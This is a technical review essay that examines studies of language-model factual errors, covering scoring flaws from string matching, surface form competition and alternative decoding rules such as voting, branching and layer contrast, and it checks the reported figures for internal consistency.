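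Yeom and colleagues recognize the problem and sort the divergences into two types by their second token. In Type B, the second token fits no alias, as when the model writes Adam Lambert for Adam Smith. In Type A, the first two tokens fit an alias and the reply goes wrong later. They then measure the entropy of the second token, which is zero if one continuation is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more continuations.

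When the second token does not match any of the aliases, its entropy averages 3.19 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-70B Instruct. After "Adam", the small model still spreads its probability over many continuations, so "Adam" looks much more like a guess at a common first name than like knowledge of Adam Smith. The large model's probability is more concentrated, but "Smith" may still get very little of it, because entropy measures only how widely the probability is spread. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the right name would give the share for "Smith", but the paper does not report that product.

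When the first two tokens fit an alias, the second-token entropy is far lower: 0.45 in the smallest Qwen model, 0.10 in Llama-3.1-70B Instruct and 0.05 in Qwen2.5-72B Instruct. In these cases the reply departs from the aliases at the third token or later, so this entropy is measured before the error. Yeom and colleagues take the low values as evidence that large tuned models commit to a whole wrong phrase at the first token. A simpler explanation is that the model is completing a name it has started, since tokens are often fragments of words and the next piece of a name is usually obvious after the first. How sure the model was when it departed from the aliases has not been measured.

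The divergences include cases with very high concept mass. One appendix table sorts the replies of Qwen3.5-9B Instruct by concept mass and gives a percentage for each band. According to the caption, all of these replies are wrong, but the counts add up to 1,507, the total of the model's 667 commitment failures and 840 correct replies, so the percentages must be error rates. On that reading, the share of wrong replies falls from 75% for concept mass between 0.2 and 0.4 to 31% for concept mass of 0.8 or more. The top band contains about 262 of the 667 commitment failures.

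In each of these 262 cases, the model put at least 80% of its probability on tokens that can begin the right answer, but the scorer rejected the reply. A wrong token could have a probability of at most 0.2, so it could be the most probable token only if the right answer had at least five alias tokens, each less probable than the wrong one. The cases are therefore almost all divergences rather than selection failures, and they make up nearly half of this model's 539 divergences. Either the tokens that can begin the right answer mostly led to other answers, or some of the rejected replies were right.

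### Right answers marked wrong

The paper's examples give some reason to suspect the scoring. Yeom and colleagues give "Saint Petersburg Beach" for Saint Petersburg and "New York Times" for New York as examples of divergences in which the first two tokens fit an alias. The scoring rule would accept both replies, as it would "George Washington Carver", so none of the three could be among the roughly 506 cases of this type in Llama-3.1-70B Instruct.

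They could include replies that match the start of an alias for two tokens but never complete one. Examples are "King George V" for "King George VI", which is a real error, and a shortened right answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the question of where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, with "Tulsa, Oklahoma" as the accepted answer. If the list of aliases has no shorter form, a model that replies "Tulsa" fails the string test. Its concept mass can still be close to 1 and its second-token entropy close to zero, as in the reported data.

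The accuracy figures also look low. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, by the same kind of string matching and got 50.7% on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 71.0% on TriviaQA. The newer Llama-3.1-70B Instruct got 44.7% on a mixture of the two, which is less than GPT-3.5 got on the harder set alone. The studies differ in prompts and in the exact questions, and Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time. GPT-3.5 also wrote longer replies, which are more likely to contain an alias of the right answer. Still, the newer model's lower accuracy suggests that the short-answer format or the scoring lowered the Llama model's score.

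Wang and colleagues also judged every reply by hand, so we can estimate how often string matching fails. The table's last column combines their accuracy figures with the rate at which string matching agreed with the human verdicts.

| Question set and model | Right, by human verdict | Right, by string matching | Share of rejected replies that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% | about 30% |
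| Natural Questions, GPT-4 | 78.8% | 61.8% | about 45% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 71.0% | about 26% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4 | 90.2% | 82.1% | about 47% |

In all four rows, string matching almost never accepted a wrong reply. It rejected between 22% and 23% of the right answers on Natural Questions and a little under 10% on TriviaQA, with nearly the same rates for both models. But the share of rejected replies that were actually right is much higher for the stronger model, because it gives more right answers that can be rejected by mistake and fewer wrong ones.

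That pattern matters for the commitment-failure rates, which also rise with model size. If the scorer also marked 10% to 23% of right answers wrong in the data of Yeom and colleagues, about 150 to 400 of the 1,659 errors of Llama-3.1-70B Instruct (9% to 24%) would be right answers, compared with 2% to 5% of the 1B model's errors. These figures are illustrative because the 10% to 23% range comes from other models with other reply styles. But some of the apparent increase in commitment failures with size could come from the scorer alone.

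Whether a right answer missing from the alias list would count as a commitment failure depends on its first token. A shortened or reordered version of an accepted name usually begins in the same way, so it has a high concept mass and looks like a divergence. A different name for the same thing begins differently. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Beijing's former name, for which NQ-Open accepts "Peking" but not the equally correct "Jicheng". If a model gave "Jicheng" a probability of 0.6 and "Peking" 0.3, "Jicheng" would be mislabeled as a dominant competitor, a wrong token twice as probable as everything on the alias list.

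Kamalloo and colleagues had two people judge the answers of 12 systems to 301 NQ-Open questions, with a third person settling disagreements. InstructGPT, given 64 worked examples, scored 33.9% by exact matching and 75.8% by human judgment. The size of this difference does not apply to the results of Yeom and colleagues, who used substring matching, which is less strict. For example, if the accepted answer is "1995", exact matching rejects "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", but substring matching accepts it. Substring matching would still miss some other types of correct answer, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or "the 16th century" for "1524" (if one accepts the looser date).

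Longer alias lists would help. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added names from knowledge bases and found that exact-match scores rose on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They then had people check that the added answers were valid. The same lists determine the concept mass, so a missing alias can distort both the score and the probability measurement.

String matching can also accept wrong answers. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses a similar rule and notes that a short reference answer can match inside an unrelated word, and that a match counts anywhere in the output, even after the point where the reply should have ended. The human verdicts of Wang and colleagues suggest that such false acceptances are much rarer than false rejections, at least for the two models in the table.

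Asking a language model to judge the replies is a common alternative, but the result depends heavily on the instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared such judges with human labels on 900 answers from three open models. When told to flag anything that the reference answer did not support, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had accepted. When told to flag only contradictions and false claims, it wrongly flagged 40. A measure of word overlap mostly erred by accepting false answers, and it missed 70 of 134 from Llama-3-8B even with the best possible threshold.

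Valjakka and colleagues did not test substring matching, so their error rates do not apply to it, but their human labels are a useful comparison. Their three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hallucinated in 30% of their answers to TriviaQA questions, where one false detail was enough to count an otherwise right answer as a hallucination. Yeom and colleagues counted 67% of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct's answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions as wrong. If half of those questions came from TriviaQA and the model got 30% of them wrong, its overall error rate could not exceed 65%, even if it got every NQ-Open question wrong. The mixture may lean toward NQ-Open, and very short answers may be less accurate, but right answers that substring matching missed would also help explain the difference.

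No one has yet published human judgments of the commitment failures themselves, so for now 47% is best read as the share of rejected replies that had a high concept mass. Some of those replies were right answers.

### Conflicting figures for long answers

Yeom and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-9B Instruct to answer in complete sentences, where the answer comes several tokens into the reply. They located the commitment step in 500 of these replies and tracked the concept mass around it. In the main text, the right answer's concept mass at that step averages 0.92 in correct replies and 0.77 in wrong ones. They present the 0.77 as evidence that the model often has the right answer when it writes a different one.

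The appendix for this passage reports the opposite result. Wrong replies there have almost no concept mass at any step, and the researchers interpret them as cases where the model does not know the answer. Both accounts concern the same model, question sets and instruction, so at least one is wrong.

The average of 0.77 for long answers looks doubtful given the short-answer results. Most of this model's wrong short replies have a concept mass below 0.2, and the appendix table of mass bands implies that their overall average is at most 0.37. An average of 0.77 would also mean that most wrong answers in full sentences begin with the same token as the right one, since any other token could have an average probability of at most 0.23. The researchers kept only replies that referred to a single clear answer, which may have raised the average, but it is hard to see how it could have doubled it.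 The long-answer result can't be used as evidence for either side until this conflict is resolved.

### Right answers among the top five tokens

An older and simpler measurement uses ranks instead of probabilities. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, asked models questions built from databases and checked whether the right answer was among the k most probable tokens. On DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama3-8B ranked the right answer first in 17.2% of cases and in the top five in 57.9%. They concluded that models store much more knowledge than they express. They open with the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State while giving a high score to "Olympia".

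Finding the right answer among a model's five most probable tokens is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer down to ten equally plausible cities in Washington State. Its top five will include the right one half the time, even though the model can't distinguish it from the other nine. A token's rank also doesn't show how probable it is. If an answer has a concept mass of 0.2, at most four others can have as much, but a token in fifth place may have a probability of only 1%.

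The matching rule is also loose. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Bern" is a hit for "Berlin". Chance matches must be common among 100 tokens. Llama3-8B has a hit among its top 100 tokens for 90.5% of questions about the most frequently mentioned DBpedia entities and 87.1% of questions about the rarest, although its accuracy falls from 9.8% to 5.1%. On the rarest films in the IMDB database, it has a hit for 53.5% of questions and answers 2.2% correctly. If the hit rate measured knowledge, it would probably depend more on whether the model can answer.

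Even when the correct token ranks first, the model often answers wrongly. The 17.2% is well above its accuracy on any of the three DBpedia groups. The 57.9% is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which gives the same model top-five rates of 48.3% on frequent entities, 42.4% on middling ones and 36.9% on rare ones. No average of those three can reach 57.9%.

Many of the failures were also uninformative replies rather than false statements. The prompt gave the models the option of replying "unsure", and more than half of Llama3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or repetitive. When the right answer ranks second to "unsure", the model has declined to guess, which is a different problem from confidently giving a wrong answer.

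To test how much knowledge lay behind those replies, Tao and colleagues discarded "unsure", blanks and very common words, added the highest-ranked remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. Accuracy on the most frequent entities rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama3-70B. The ranking therefore contains some usable answers, especially in the larger model, but for Llama3-8B the gain is a small fraction of the gap between its original accuracy and its top-five score. Scoring the same five tokens against the answer to another question of the same type, such as the capital of Oregon, would give a fairer baseline. Only the excess over that rate would be evidence that the model connects the right answer with the question.

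## Experiments that change the decoding rule

If the decoding rule causes an error, another rule using only the same probabilities should correct it. Many alternative rules also use other information, such as how common an answer is or how the model's layers differ. If one of these rules corrects an error, the original decoding rule may not have caused it.

### Surface form competition

The idea that an answer can lose probability to its own paraphrases comes from multiple-choice tests. Researchers used to score a model on these by taking the option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. The model may give a high probability to a bath of some kind but put most of it on "bathtub", which isn't an option. They call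 this surface form competition. Similarly, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Their remedy is to divide by the probability that the answer would have without the question:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

For one of the tests, the generic prompt is just "? the answer is:". The numbers below are invented, in millionths.

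| Answer | After the question | After the generic prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 20 | 0.1 | 200 |
| puddle | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| bathtub (not an option) | 5,000 | 20 | 250 |

The model would choose "puddle" if it ranked the answers by plain probability, and "whirlpool bath" if it ranked them by the new score. The two words for a bath also get similar scores, although one is 250 times as probable as the other.

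Holtzman and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 and GPT-3 without further training. For the largest GPT-3 model, it was best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets, but it did much worse than another method on some of the others.

| Test (accuracy of the largest GPT-3, %) | Plain probability | Average log-probability per token | Domain-conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, school science | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
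| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA, causes and effects | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag, continuing a passage | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

"Surface Form Competition" reversed the COPA questions to test whether competition between different wordings of the same answer was the cause. Instead of comparing "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because", it compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each. The scored words are then the same for both options, which removes the competition. In the original order, "it was 3:30 AM" was about 55 times less probable than "it was 3 AM", but in the reversed order the two wordings scored equally well.

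Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does worse, but their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Across the eight model sizes, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability by 0.7 points on average, though accuracy fell for three of them. Using the domain-conditional score on the original questions raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit of reversing, but the domain-conditional score probably does more than remove competition.

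For two options of one token each, dividing by the generic probabilities subtracts the selection margin under the generic prompt from the margin under the question. This leaves (w(g) − w(v)) · (h − h_generic), which is close to the part of the margin that is specific to the question. The score therefore removes the advantage of common words, whether or not the right answer has aliases. It also adds information from a second run of the model on another prompt. For both reasons, its gains do not measure how many errors come from alias splitting.

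### When competition can change the answer

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* defines competition as the probability on all the wordings of the options other than the listed ones:

competition = Σ over options [P(all wordings of the option) − P(listed wording)]

The probability that goes to other wordings of the listed answers is hard to measure because nobody can list every wording, but it cannot exceed the total probability outside the listed options. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, competition between wordings cannot have changed the choice. For example, if the leading options have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30 and the other listed options have none, the remainder is 0.30 and the gap is 0.10, so competition might have changed the choice. If the prompt raises the leading probabilities to 0.55 and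 0.40, the remainder is 0.05 and the gap is 0.15, so competition cannot have changed it.

Showing the model the answer options and one or two examples is a simple way to reduce the probability it gives to tokens outside those options. When instruction-tuned models were given two worked examples, competition from such tokens could have affected at most 5% of the questions in each of three test sets.

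More probability on the options did not always mean more right answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the rank correlation across prompts between probability on the options and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, and −0.84 for GPT-3 curie, a base model. Showing a model the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that total by only about 3 points, but raised accuracy by about 12. The probability on the options therefore mostly reflects whether the model has identified the format.

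In the same experiments, the domain-conditional score improved accuracy whenever the prompt left out the answer options. When the prompt included them, the score usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, which do best with the options shown. One reason may be that dividing by the generic probability penalises answers that fit many questions. Suppose "water" is right and has probability 0.20 after the question and 0.02 after the generic prompt, while "brine" has 0.01 and 0.0002. "Water" then scores 10 and "brine" scores 50, so the model's answer is "brine".

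For multiple-choice tests, the paper recommends showing instruction-tuned models a lettered list and scoring the letters. This largely solves the problem of competing wordings because it leaves almost no room for them. Free answers have no such list, and Holtzman and colleagues left free generation to future work. Work on commitment failures returned to the same question in 2026.

### Grouping tokens in free answers

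In an appendix, Yeom and colleagues report a direct test on first-token selection failures. They grouped the 50 most probable tokens at the commitment step and chose the group with the largest total probability instead of the single most probable token. This adds no information about which answer is right. The table converts their percentages into counts. The last column gives the most failures that perfect grouping could fix, which is half of each model's selection failures, because the wrong token is a dominant competitor in at least half of them.

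| Model | Selection failures | Repaired by grouping | Repaired, as share of all errors | Ceiling for perfect grouping, as share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B instruction-tuned | 170 | 4 (2.4%) | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B instruction-tuned | 114 | 2 (1.8%) | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B base | 210 | 12 (5.7%) | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B base | 119 | 8 (6.7%) | 0.4% | 3.0% |

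For Llama-3.1-70B Instruct, the rule corrected about 4 of 1,659 errors. Alias splitting could still account for more errors, because the rule probably grouped too few tokens together. Yeom and colleagues describe the tokens as "normalized" without defining the term, but it most likely means ignoring capital letters and leading spaces. That would merge "Saint" with "saint" but not with "St" or "C". Such a rule would fail even on the paper's own cathedral example, where "Saint" has a probability of 0.244 and "Mos" has 0.312. The alias tokens other than "Saint", "C" and "St" add up to 0.011, so merging all of them with "Saint" would raise its total only to 0.255.

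The true share for perfect grouping therefore lies between the two columns, and for the instruction-tuned models it is probably well below the ceiling. In two thirds of the selection failures of Llama-3.1-70B Instruct, one token has at least 95% of the concept mass. Regrouping can repair such a failure only if the wrong token leads the top alias by less than about 5% of the alias's probability. Apart from those near-ties, regrouping could repair at most 57 failures, or 3.4% of all errors. For Qwen2.5-72B Instruct, the same calculation gives at most 21 failures, or 1.1%.

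The gain in accuracy is probably smaller than the gain in repaired first tokens, for two reasons. First, the repair rate seems to count a failure as repaired once the chosen group belongs to the right answer, but the continuation can still go wrong. In Llama-3.1-70B Instruct, 610 replies began with a fitting token and then went wrong, compared with 1,288 right replies at a similar level of concept mass. Second, the rule could turn right answers into wrong ones by merging tokens that begin different answers. Yeom and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

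They suggest that grouping by meaning would correct "a meaningful fraction" of selection failures. That seems plausible only for base models and small models, where more of the probability is split.

### Comparing whole answers

Grouping first tokens cannot help with multi-token divergences, which are far more numerous, because the emitted token already belongs to the right answer. It also cannot correct the error in the Boston example, where "New" has a higher probability than the first token of a more probable whole answer. Correcting these errors requires a rule that takes later tokens into account.

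One such rule is to sample many replies, sort them by meaning and return the answer with the most votes. As the number of replies grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its total probability over all wordings. Voting therefore corrects both alias splitting and the Boston error. Software that sorts the replies needs to know which wordings mean the same, but not which answer is right, so this still counts as regrouping. (Researchers also use repeated sampling to test what a model knows, which is a different purpose.)

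With few samples, the vote is noisy. Suppose that in the cathedral example all the listed first tokens lead to the cathedral and "Mos" leads to one wrong answer. About 50% of replies would then name the cathedral and 31% the wrong answer. The cathedral would win a vote over 20 replies roughly 80% of the time, and a vote over 100 replies about 98% of the time.

The result of a vote also depends on the temperature, because adding votes makes an error more certain when a wrong answer has the larger total probability. At T = 0.5, "Mos" is more probable than all the cathedral's first tokens together, so a vote over an unlimited number of replies would return the wrong answer. Yeom and colleagues tested only greedy decoding and leave sampling to future work, so their data do not show how many commitment failures a vote would correct.

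Minimum-risk decoding generalises the vote. It chooses the reply y that is most similar on average to the other replies the model might have given:

choose y to maximise Σ P(y′) · similarity(y, y′)

If similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, this is the same as the vote. Other measures give partial credit, which can raise the scores of wrong answers that resemble each other. In the Boston example, suppose a measure of shared words gives any two of the "New" places a similarity of 0.5. New York's score is then its own 0.234 plus half of the 0.286 that New Jersey and New Orleans have together, or 0.377, just below Boston's 0.380. With a similarity of 0.6, New York's score is 0.406, which is higher than Boston's. A measure of meaning would avoid this, since New York and New Jersey are different answers.

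Branching is a way to look ahead that takes less computation. The program starts several continuations from the most probable first tokens and then compares them. In the Boston example, following both "New" and "Boston" is enough to find the better answer. But branching without grouping does not fix alias splitting. In the cathedral example, "Saint" has a probability of 0.244 and "Mos" has 0.312, a ratio of 0.78. The continuation through "Saint" therefore overtakes the one through "Mos" only if the rest of the wrong answer is less than 78% as probable as the rest of "Saint Basil's Cathedral".

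Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, built CoCoA, a decoder that branches wherever a second token has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. It continues from each token that meets this threshold for a short span, then scores the spans by their probability, with a penalty for disagreement between the model's middle layers. The penalty adds information from hidden states, but the researchers also report results with its weight set to zero, which leaves only the branching.

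The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers. Answers of "I have no comment" usually count as truthful, so a rise in truthfulness may only reflect more refusals. The table therefore shows both the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and the truthfulness of its remaining answers.

| Decoding rule | Refusals | Truthful answers | False answers |
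|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.5% | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching alone | 23.3% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Branching with the layer penalty | 22.1% | 57.4% | 20.5% |

Branching alone cut false answers by more than a third, but a rise in refusals accounted for most of the drop. Truthful answers rose by less than 3 points, which could be partly chance. The result is good evidence that changing the decoding rule can reduce false answers, but weak evidence that the model already represented the true answers and greedy decoding failed to select them.

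Adding the penalty mainly made the answers more informative. Among replies that were not refusals, the share rated informative rose from 72% to 83%, while the share rated truthful rose only from 72% to 74%.

### Contrasting early and late layers

Another family of methods compares the model's final probabilities with those from an earlier stage of the same run. DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, applies the readout to the hidden state of an earlier layer as well as the last one. It then favours tokens whose probability has grown between the two:

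score(v) = log P_final(v) − log P_early(v)

Among tokens whose final probability is above a set fraction of the top token's, DoLa chooses the one whose probability grows by the largest ratio between an earlier layer and the final layer. With invented early probabilities, suppose that "Mos" goes from 0.30 to 0.312, a ratio of 1.04, and "Saint" goes from 0.05 to 0.244, a ratio of 4.9. DoLa would choose "Saint". The method resembles the domain-conditional score, but its baseline is an earlier layer instead of the generic prompt. It can therefore correct errors that involve no alias splitting, because it reduces the advantage of a wrong token that was already probable in the earlier layer. DoLa uses information that the final probabilities do not contain, so a correction by DoLa is at least as much evidence of weak support at the readout as of a bad decoding rule.

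Subbalakshmi and colleagues compared DoLa with greedy decoding, DeCoRe and their own method. DeCoRe contrasts the model with a copy whose retrieval heads (parts that look up information in earlier text) are switched off. The table gives the percentage of truthful replies on TruthfulQA multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, with refusal rates in brackets.

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | DeCoRe | CoCoA |
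|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 (14%) | 44.1 (17%) | 48.6 (34%) | 50.2 (22%) |
| Mistral-7B | 49.9 (20%) | 48.7 (21%) | 40.8 (35%) | 53.4 (16%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 (6%) | 32.1 (31%) | 24.2 (47%) | 42.3 (7%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7 (23%) | 27.5 (55%) | 19.9 (55%) | 40.2 (37%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2 (19%) | 34.3 (44%) | none, output unusable | 51.9 (18%) |

DoLa beats greedy decoding on one of five models, and DeCoRe beats it on one of the four it worked with. The version of CoCoA shown here beats it on two, though another version also gains about 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B. The product of truthfulness and informativeness is a rough measure, because a method can score well with replies that are truthful or informative but seldom both. The results also come from a competing team, which may not have tuned DoLa and DeCoRe as carefully as its own method.

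DoLa also did worse on a version of Natural Questions that supplies a passage with each question. The share of Qwen2.5-14B's replies that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 48.3% to 39.0%, and the share judged truthful fell from 89.8% to 81.3%. CoCoA raised exact matches to 51.2% but slightly lowered judged truthfulness, to 89.0%, so the gain in exact matches may come from changes in wording. Because the passage contains the answer, these questions mostly test reading and provide little evidence about recalling facts.

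Contrastive decoding may improve a score for reasons other than the contrast itself. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this for models that describe images in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The methods they studied run the model a second time with worse input, such as an image with random noise added, and subtract the resulting logits from the original ones. In theory, this suppresses objects that the model would mention even without seeing them.

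Bendre and colleagues measured the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an object not in the image. Ordinary sampling gave 57.4%, and two contrastive methods gave 57.2% and 51.8%. Sampling without contrast, but only from tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, gave 53.4%. Greedy decoding gave the lowest rate, 50.0%. When they replaced the term that the contrastive methods subtract with random noise of similar size, the rates were 51.4% and 51.5%, so the noise did at least as well as the contrast. The contrast also raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them.

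These experiments do not directly apply to DoLa, which contrasts layers instead of inputs. Subbalakshmi and colleagues also used greedy decoding as their baseline, so a shift from sampling towards greedy decoding cannot explain their gains. A control with random noise would still be useful for text. If noise of the same size reduced false answers as much as the difference between layers does, the improvement could not come from the layers.

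## Tests that ask for the same fact in different ways

Other studies vary the prompt and examine only the replies, so researchers can also test models whose developers keep the probabilities private. If a model gives a fact under one prompt but not under another, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the failure, unless the correct reply was a guess or was inferred from the prompt.

### Errors on facts the model has already given

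Simhi and colleagues first find out which facts a model gives reliably. They ask it each question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. Each prompt starts with three worked examples. They count the model as knowing a fact if all six replies exactly match the reference answer.

The researchers then put text in front of the question and decode greedily again. In the "child" version, the user is struggling with a big school project and asks for help. In the "Alice-Bob" version, two students only need to pass a hard test, and Bob, the weaker one, answers the questions. The Alice-Bob text also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The paper's counts imply that the added text led to errors on 2% to 20% of known questions, depending on the model, the question set and the version.

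For Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, 10% to 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the measure and the question set. In the child version of TriviaQA, Mistral-7B made 691 errors on about 19,600 known questions. Roughly a fifth of those errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, so high-certainty errors occurred on about 0.7% of the known questions. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

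Simhi and colleagues argue that the confident errors are not noise, because they recur across prompts. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Mistral-7B made a confident error under either prompt, 28% had one under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. But the figure for the least confident errors was 23%, so confidence explains little of the recurrence in this model. The difference is clearer in the instruction-tuned model, at 36% for confident errors and 14% for the least confident.

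They also tested three methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain. One measured uncertainty by the first token's probability, another by the average improbability of sampled replies, and the third by the variety among those replies. All three let a substantial share of the errors through, and the third did worst. Some errors get through partly by definition, since a filter for uncertain replies passes the certain ones. A stricter threshold would stop more errors but also more right answers.

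Some answers counted as errors may be right. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", the more exact term. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, its instruction-tuned version changed from June Lockhart, in the original series, to Molly Parker, in the 2018 remake. These are two of the six examples in the paper, too few to estimate how often this happens. Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors for reasons such as similar wording, but that kind of filter can't catch a second right answer that is worded differently.

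Their follow-up, *HACK*, shows that ordinary prompts have a similar effect. For example, an instruction to be truthful changed Llama's answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. When told to be accurate and truthful, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, and to 8% to 12% of such questions from Natural Questions. With the Alice-Bob text, the rates were only slightly higher, at 4% to 6% and 9% to 14%.

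The pressure on Bob to do just well enough therefore seems to have little effect. All these prompts contain one worked example instead of three, which may itself explain some of the errors. Some "known" facts may also be less secure than six right replies suggest. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and one rival 0.2, with the rest spread thinly. At a temperature of 0.5, it gives the right answer about 86% of the time and gets all five samples right almost half the time. A new prompt that shifts the gap between the two answers by one logit in the rival's favor would make the rival more likely than the right answer.

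To check its labels, *HACK* added a vector to the model's hidden states to move them towards states typical of right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had failed in all six tries. The difference supports the labels. However, the model already usually answered the known questions correctly, so almost any disturbance might have restored some of the right answers. Adding a random vector of the same size would help test this.

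*HACK* also gives enough figures to estimate how common such errors are. On TriviaQA, 66% of the questions counted as known for Llama-3.1-8B, and it got 5.2% of those wrong under realistic prompts, which is 3.4% of all questions. It got another 30.6% of all questions wrong in all six tries. If it also gets those wrong under the new prompts, about a tenth of its errors are on known questions. Across the three models and both question sets, the share is 4% to 10%. *HACK* classes 9% to 43% of these errors as certain, so certain errors on known questions would make up roughly 0.4% to 4% of all wrong answers.

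### Missing facts and failures of recall

That estimate counts a fact as never learned if the model fails the same question about it, worded the same way, six times. Calderon and colleagues test this assumption with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Gemini-2.5-Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded a fact if a web search showed that any of its questions had several possible answers.

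One of the facts tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Two questions test whether a model has encoded this fact. Both give the article's opening, which names three founders, and stop just before Paterson's name. Of the four ordinary questions, two ask for the bassist and two ask which band he helped form. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the first two questions, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four ordinary questions.

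Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, with and without reasoning before the answer, and sorted facts into five profiles. The table omits the smallest profile, facts that a model did not encode but answered correctly after reasoning, which accounts for at most 1% of facts for these models. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of encoded facts the model did not know without reasoning that it knew with reasoning.

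| Model | Not encoded or known | Encoded, never known | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, known directly | Recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 34% |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 21% |
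| Gemma3-12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 18% |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4% |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both frontier models at the time, encode 95% and 98% of the facts, respectively. They encode 75% and 87% of the facts that they do not know even with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is the main obstacle for such models, and that larger models improve mostly by encoding more facts.

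This share is much larger than the 4% to 10% from *HACK*, and model size is not the only reason. Gemma3-12B is not much larger than the models in *HACK*, yet it encodes about 53% of the facts that it does not know directly. The questions also differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. *HACK* counts a fact as known only if the model gives six right replies to an ordinary question, whereas Calderon and colleagues look for any sign of the fact in a passage close to the training text.

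The standard for counting a fact as known is also stricter than the standard for counting it as encoded. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time under every prompt. It passes a question if at least five of eight replies are right, which happens 36% of the time. It passes at least one of the two encoding questions 59% of the time, but all four ordinary questions only 2% of the time. The fact would usually count as encoded but not known, even though the model was equally accurate under every prompt. This difference in standards is unlikely to explain most of the frontier results, because nearly all facts still count as encoded when the threshold rises to 0.99, which effectively requires every gradable reply to be right.

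Requiring correct answers in both directions matters more. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 83% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for about 65%. So in about half of its recall failures, it answers both direct questions correctly, which follow the order of the original text, and fails at least one reverse question. These failures are real, but a user who asked only the direct question would not see them.

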